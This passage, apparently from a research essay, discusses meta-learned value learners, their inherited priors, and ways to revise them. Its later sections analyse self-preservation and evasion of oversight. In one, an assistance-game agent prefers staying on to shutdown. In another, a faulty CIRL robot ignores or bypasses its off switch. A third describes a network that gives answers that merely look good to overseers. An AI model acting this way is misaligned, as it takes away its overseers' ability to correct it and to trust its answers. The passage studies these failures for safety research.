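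These are worst cases, and the right prior can exclude them. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that if a person's true reward function probably belongs to a restricted set, and the learner searches only that set, it needs protection only from errors within the set. Meta-training could restrict the learner in this way. This would keep it from inferring implausible rewards, but users whose values lie outside the set would be worse off.

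The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues give good reason to expect that better human models usually help, while Skalse and Abate show that a small modelling error does not guarantee a small error about values. The modelling error is large for the steered user, whose actual behaviour is far from the human model.

The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes ordinary noisy planning concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separated the error caused by a wrong model of the environment from the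 error caused by limited data. More comparisons directly reduce only the error from limited data.

### When the user objects

The steered user could say, "I don't want A." Whether this helps depends on how reliably such statements reflected what simulated users wanted in meta-training. If users who wanted A said it as often as those who did not, the rule learned to ignore the statement, and repeating it changes nothing. If 55% of such statements were sincere, the user would have to make 110 of them to bring odds of 3.5 billion to one back to even, assuming the rule treats each as independent evidence. If 99% were sincere, five would be enough. If the simulated users never spoke, the training loss did not determine how the rule would respond.

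A LessWrong discussion raised this problem for meta-learned value learners. In *Alignment and Deep Learning*, a poster called Aiyen proposed training an AI in a virtual world with many simulated users who have different values. The AI would earn reward for fulfilling each user's original values, so it would gain nothing by changing them. After learning to do this for many kinds of user, it would learn human values.

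One commenter replied that a system trained this way might not generalize to humans. Another said that unless some of the simulated users had addictions they did not want, the AI would learn that a smoker who wants to quit actually wants to keep smoking and complain about it. Aiyen answered that a human psychologist might conclude the same, and suggested that a capable AI could treat the craving and the wish to avoid harm as two real wants and try to satisfy both. Aiyen conceded that a less capable AI with the same beliefs might just keep the smoker smoking.

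Others worried that badly programmed users would teach the AI lessons that don't apply to people, or that it would later gain options it never had in training, such as hacking into other computers. A commenter supported the idea by comparing it to a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulations with widely varying physics and then used in the real world. But engineers can list the physical quantities that might vary, such as friction and weight, much more easily than the ways people's actions can differ from what they want, which weakens the comparison.

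The discussion contains no experiments. AssistanceZero, the *Minecraft* assistant trained with simulated builders, has since shown that the idea can work with real people for a narrow set of goals. But its builders did not act against their own wishes, as some smokers do, so any claim that a meta-learned rule would or would not handle such people correctly is still an extrapolation.

### Values that change

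A rule that assumes fixed values can be slow to adapt when they change. Suppose a user wants A and picks it in 45 of 50 choices, then comes to want B and picks B 90% of the time. Under the rule from the earlier example, A starts with a lead of 40 choices, which shrinks by an average of 0.8 per new choice, so the rule needs about 50 more choices to rate A and B equally likely. If the rule assumed a 1% chance of a change before each choice, it would assign B a fairly high probability after three choices of B in a row. More feedback eventually corrects the mistake, unless the user changes again first.

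People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human mistakes assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed. A method that assumes this could mistake a person's early experiments for lasting preferences.

Correcting a mistaken assumption about values is not only a statistical problem if an assistant can influence what a user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods may reward an AI for changing people's preferences or for keeping them from changing. If the interface eventually makes the steered user want A, new feedback will confirm the rule's original mistake. Someone then has to decide whether the user's earlier or later preference should count, because no amount of choice data can settle it.

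### Is an inherited bias worse than any other?

Many of these results would also hold if an engineer had written the rule by hand. *Meta-learned models of cognition* notes that hand-designed Bayesian models also commit to a prior and likelihood. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, a list of claims posted on LessWrong, adds that programmers who correct a value learner's "errors" often put their own preferences into it. Replacing a learned rule with a hand-written one would therefore not remove the problem. In the *Minecraft* and flight-booking experiments, some hand-written assumptions about people worked worse than learned ones.

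A learned rule is harder to check than a hand-written one, where an engineer can find the number 0.9 in the program and ask where it came from. *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that if a learned rule for identifying values has no compact form that people can understand, good behaviour during development gives little confidence about behaviour afterwards. A rule such as "something good happened if the humans smiled" might pass every small test and fail later. Researchers can now recover the prior of a small network that predicts coin flips, but they are far from being able to recover a language model's assumptions about regret or addiction.

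Modern language models are trained on so much text that it plausibly covers nearly all human values, which weakens the worry about values with zero prior probability. That text also includes many accounts of people who smoke and wish they didn't, so a language model probably has better assumptions about the smoker than an AI trained with simulated users. But a model's training can cover a value without giving it the right weight. In Christian and colleagues' results, the two families of model still ranked love and freedom differently from each other after the same feedback, although both had certainly been trained on text about these values.

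People also inherit their ways of learning about values from evolution, family and culture. Armstrong and Mindermann use this to explain how people can judge what others want. Behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants, yet people often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Any value learner, human or artificial, therefore needs inherited assumptions, and the concern is whether a particular system has suitable ones.

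Human assumptions can be unreliable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about whether their own choices had been rational. But people make different mistakes, so a friend may notice what a doctor or an employer missed. A single frozen rule serving millions of users could misread everyone in the steered user's position in the same way. This is an extrapolation from how frozen rules work, and none of these studies measured it.

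## Can an inherited bias be revised later?

If a frozen rule produces the same wrong inference about what millions of people want, its designers will want to correct it. They could build in uncertainty about the prior, restart the outer loop, let the rule modify itself, or state the prior in words that people can check. Each method leaves some assumptions in place, and a system that acts on its beliefs about what people want may have a reason to resist correction.

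### Uncertainty about the prior

A hyperprior spreads probability over several possible priors. Suppose a learner draws coins from a bag and thinks it equally likely that their biases follow Beta(1,1), where every bias is equally common, or Beta(20,20), where most coins are nearly fair. The first coin lands heads ten times in ten tosses. The probability of this is 1/11, or 9.1%, under Beta(1,1). Under Beta(20,20) it is

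(20/40) × (21/41) × … × (29/49) ≈ 0.24%

The odds therefore shift to about 37 to 1 in favour of Beta(1,1). The learner forecasts a 91% chance of another head, while a learner with only the Beta(20,20) prior would forecast 60%.

For a single coin, the hyperprior adds nothing, because an even mixture of two priors is another prior. It makes a difference when the learner draws a second coin and keeps the 37-to-1 odds. The value learner that started every user at nine-to-one odds in favour of short answers could use the same method if it had a memory that lasted from one user to the next. With a Beta(9,1) belief about the share of users who want short answers, it would also start at 90%, but after 1,000 users who all wanted long answers, its estimate would fall to 9/1,010, or about 0.9%.

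The learner remains limited to the two coin priors. Both have a mean of 50%, so even if every coin in the bag lands heads 90% of the time, the learner gives the millionth coin a 50% chance of landing heads on its first toss.

Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, turned this idea into a method for neural networks. The designer chooses a hyperprior H₀ before seeing any tasks. The outer loop then produces a hyperposterior H, which is a distribution over priors that suit the training tasks. For each new task, the learner draws a prior from H and updates it on the task's data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new tasks is at most

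average training error + a term for the data in each task + √[ (KL(H‖H₀) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ]

where n is the number of training tasks. The middle term shrinks as the tasks supply more examples, and the last shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The further H moves from H₀, the weaker the guarantee. With a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.4 for five tasks, which guarantees nothing because errors are at most 1. For 1,000 tasks it is 0.10.

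In the practical version, H₀ and H are both Gaussians whose widths people choose in advance. H₀ is centred on zero, and training moves only the centre of H. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, so it doesn't cover a later population of users who want different things.

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) presents a method that learns a prior over a network's weights, which people can't easily choose by hand because individual weights have no obvious meaning. Each layer has a Gaussian prior whose mean and covariance are learned from many datasets. For each layer, a second network converts every example into an artificial observation with its own noise level. Exact Gaussian updating then gives an approximate posterior for that layer's weights.

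Unlike most learned rules, this one stores the prior and the updating procedure in separate parameters. A designer can therefore fix part of the prior, such as that for the last layer, and learn the rest. Rochussen and Fortuin suggest this for cases with few training datasets, where a fully flexible prior would overfit. The separation should also make the prior easier to replace later, though the updating networks might work less well with a prior they were not trained with. The Gaussian form, the architecture and the assumption that all datasets come from one source remain fixed.

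A designer could also put a distribution over the width of the hyperprior, then another over the settings of that distribution. Each level relaxes an assumption in the level below but introduces one of its own. This regress is often harmless, because data from every task inform the upper levels and can outweigh a weak prior there. It is more serious when the system is learning a person's values. Behavioural data can only distinguish between human models that predict different behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that very different accounts of what a person wants can predict exactly the same behaviour.

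### Restarting the outer loop

Continued meta-training changes the rule's weights, so it can add hypotheses that the old prior excluded. The ideal rule's new prior matches the new mixture of tasks, so designers set the prior by choosing the tasks. Suppose 90% of a value learner's original training users wanted short answers, and its designers resume training with new users who all want long ones. If they train only on the new users, the ideal prior for short answers falls to zero. If they mix old and new users equally, it becomes 45%. A real network may keep some of its old behaviour for a while, but nothing in the loss preserves that behaviour once the old tasks stop appearing. Amit and Meir treat learning from a sequence of tasks as a separate problem, and their guarantee assumes that all the training tasks are available together.

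More meta-training also requires someone to supply an outer objective. If that objective rewards accurate predictions of choices, the update rule will learn that the steered user from the previous section picks A 60% of the time, but not that the user wants B. A better objective would need labels for what people want, and nobody has those labels.

More training also can't remove limits that come from the architecture. The standard formulation, as Chen and colleagues describe it, fixes the class of models and adjusts only how a model in that class learns. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) meta-trained several networks on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits, then gave them 99 labelled examples of a new task and had them predict the label of the hundredth. A transformer got 74% right and an LSTM 25%. The size of a network's working memory was a much better predictor of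 how well it learned than its number of weights.

It can also be hard to tell whether continued training is working. With a very large number of tasks, the transformer's loss barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. Giving one task extra weight in training removed the plateau. The order and frequency of new tasks may therefore determine whether the bias can be revised in the time available.

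### Rules that modify themselves

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without a designed outer loop. Their network's weight matrix W takes in an observation and produces an action, a key k, a query and a set of learning rates β. It then changes itself:

W ← W + σ(β)(ψ(v) − ψ(v̄)) ⊗ ψ(k)

Here v and v̄ are W's outputs for the query and the key, ψ squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of one list by each entry of the other. Because W also produces the key and the learning rates, each change to W affects how W changes next.

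The system starts from random weights W and stores the versions of W it passes through. It runs versions with a higher average reward more often, and no separate optimizer generates changes. On a task with two slot machines, one of which always paid, the system found the right machine after about 40 rounds of modification and selection. Hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result, was just as fast. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying network learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. It improved faster than hill climbing, which suggests that it had also become better at modifying itself. When the two slot machines swapped places at random times, the network adapted only if it received the reward as an input.

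Kirsch and Schmidhuber call these tests minimal and leave open whether the selection step is a simple outer loop. People still chose the architecture, the selection rule and the reward. In his later thesis, Kirsch warns that any fixed method for ensuring improvement can introduce an "irreversible inductive bias", so he recommends keeping that method as simple as possible.

A frozen rule can be as flexible as one that modifies itself. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that for any self-modifying network, a large enough network with fixed weights can imitate it by storing the changing weights in its memory. This flexibility depends on whether the outer loop produced fixed weights that allow it. Kirsch also suggests starting from a large language model that rewrites its own prompts, code or weights, but such a system would begin with the biases of its training text. Kirsch and Schmidhuber add that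 people will find it harder to monitor learning algorithms for biases when the algorithms are themselves learned.

### A prior that people can read

*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a neural network's implicit prior is itself a safety problem. Suppose people train a network to answer questions, some of which they can't check. The network could do well by answering accurately or by giving whatever answer will look best to the people in charge. The two strategies agree wherever people can check, but the second may be simpler, and a network's inductive bias favours simple solutions. The network could then generalize in the wrong way on the questions that matter most.

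Christiano's proposal is to learn the prior as a text, Z, that people can inspect. Z might contain facts, rules of thumb and estimates. Given a large set of labelled examples (x, y), the system searches for the text that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

For some examples, people judge how plausible a text is and predict individual labels assuming it is true. Networks learn to imitate these judgments, so that people don't have to read every example. People then use the best text to answer a sample of the new questions, and another network learns from their answers. The text transfers what was learned from the old data to the new questions, while the networks only have to predict people's judgments on questions similar to those people answered.

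The steered user's 50 choices show what this could achieve. The table compares how well three short texts explain those choices, assuming beforehand that the user is equally likely to want A or B.

| Background text | Fit, relative to the first text | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Users pick what they want 90% of the time | 1 | A |
| The interface decides 60% of choices, and users pick what they want in 90% of the rest | 4.8 million | B |
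| Users pick what they want 60% of the time | 5.8 million | A |

The data are decisive evidence against the first text but barely distinguish between the other two. The result therefore depends on Prior(Z), people's judgment of how plausible each text is. A readable prior still needs an assumption about how wants relate to behaviour, but people can see the assumption and argue about it.

Such short texts could not compete with a large network, so Christiano considered texts as long as a library, which people would consult with the help of other AI systems. *Notes on Learning the Prior* identifies scoring the whole text as a major difficulty. A text is true only if all its statements are, so a text with 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely has a 0.004% chance of being true. Statements in a real text depend on one another, and a person can judge only a few at a time.

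Checking small groups of statements is not enough to tell whether a text is consistent. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die. The statements "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" are all true together a quarter of the time, while "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" are never all true together. In both sets, each statement has a probability of one half and each pair has a probability of one quarter, so someone who checked only single statements and pairs could not tell which set was contradictory.

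Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection for texts that a neural network generates. Such a network can often move from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes through a series of closely related sentences. A statement may therefore depend on a very large number of others, which rules out the simplest ways of scoring the text in pieces.

Christiano later concluded that a competitive Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it was meant to replace. Irving thought Z might be the weights themselves. In that case, reading the prior would be no easier than interpreting the network. The networks that imitate people's judgments could also pursue other goals and give human-like answers only while doing so served those goals. Beth Barnes, who described a version of the proposal for classifying dog breeds, said nobody had a version that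 seemed likely to work. The idea remains an untested research direction.

### Would a value learner accept the revision?

These remedies work only if the system lets people apply them. A revision might disrupt the plans of a value learner that plans ahead to satisfy what it believes people want, while a model that only predicts text may have no plans to disrupt.

Assistance games, in which the assistant is uncertain about the person's goal, seem to avoid this. If the person reaches for the off switch, the assistant should conclude that it has misunderstood something and allow the shutdown. *Updated deference* describes the problem of fully updated deference, in which the assistant may have a better option than allowing the shutdown. Suppose the assistant began with three hypotheses about what the person wants, and the attempted shutdown has ruled out one. The right action is worth 1 and a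 wrong action is worth 0.

| Option | Value the assistant expects |
|---|---|
| Act now on one of the two remaining hypotheses | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let the user do the job less well | 0.8 |
| Stay on, find out which hypothesis is right, then act | 0.95 |

The assistant prefers learning to shutdown, and shutdown to guessing. This may also be good for the user if one of the assistant's hypotheses is right. If the user wants something that none of the hypotheses describes, the assistant still expects 0.95 but delivers 0.

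Making the assistant believe it cannot learn more doesn't help. It defers because it thinks people's actions reflect what they want, which also makes those actions evidence it can learn from. If some uncertainty could never be resolved, the assistant would average over it and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

The same reasoning applies to changes in the prior or the human model. The rule that used 90% reliability came to assign a probability close to 1 to the steered user wanting A. If the designers propose a new human model that would lead the assistant to choose B, a planner using the old model will expect the change to harm the user. An assistant that can predict its eventual conclusion may resist the change even before it has the evidence.

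*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, whose research centre promotes assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a method for finding human values is real progress, just as writing a correct square-root algorithm is better than guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But he replied that nobody has such a rule, and that an AI with a wrong one would still prefer to extract the information it needs and then act on its own conclusions.

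Russell also argued that the AI would let people switch it off, because it starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. This answer works if the prior includes the truth and the AI's model of the human is accurate enough. Their disagreement is mainly about what happens when one of these conditions fails, which is also when people would most need to revise the rule.

### When the model is wrong

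*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents small games in which the conditions fail. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

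When θ is 1, the faulty robot expects to gain 54 from the risky action, but the action loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, so the average loss is 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human cannot break even on average, whatever instructions they give. An off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing, because the robot compares 54 with 0 and continues. Learning θ doesn't help either, since the mistake is in how the robot uses θ. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

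If the robot's code forces it to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version will take it. Rewarding shutdown heavily makes even correct robots shut down. Compensating the robot for the reward it expects to lose works if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small benefit.

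*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether it is desirable for such robots to decide for themselves when to obey. A robot with an accurate model can do better by overruling a human mistake. One proposed safeguard has the robot follow orders for a trial period and defer permanently if its model predicts them badly. Carey shows that this can fail if the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. The human will appear to choose the same action every time, so the robot will pass the test perfectly and then take the bad action. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separately verified module, which the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

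*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a similar separation. It proves that no single reward can meet a standard list of requirements for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can be switched off or can tamper with its reward. It therefore ranks several rewards, with safety ahead of the task. This would protect a revision from errors in the task reward, but not in the safety rewards.

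*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. The agent must already know the relevant hidden facts about the person and what the person has observed, the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must be able to carry out the shutdown. A learner with a mistaken model of the person may fail the first condition without any sign of failure.

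Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (July 2026) showed in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a person can sometimes overcome a robot's strong prior with a single action. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%.

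Suppose the robot assumes that the human chooses blocks as if building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would always place a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall one would do so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot raises the probability of the wide shape to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts with the top block instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is below one third, the human cannot prevent it from completing the tall one.

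Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human chooses actions to be informative. A human who wanted the tall shape could have placed the top block, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the human wants the wide shape. With a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain of this even if it initially gave it a probability of 1%.

The result assumes that the human and the robot both know the prior, that the true goal is on the robot's list, that the human is almost perfectly rational, and that each goal has its own signal, which the human can give without doing worse at the task. In the block example, the signals are the same for every prior above zero, so the human does not need to know the exact prior. In general, though, the most informative action depends on what the robot believes, and users of a meta-learned rule rarely know its prior. If a person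 who wanted the tall shape placed a block at the side without thinking about signals, the robot would confidently build the wide one. The method lets a person choose among the goals on the robot's list but not add a new one.
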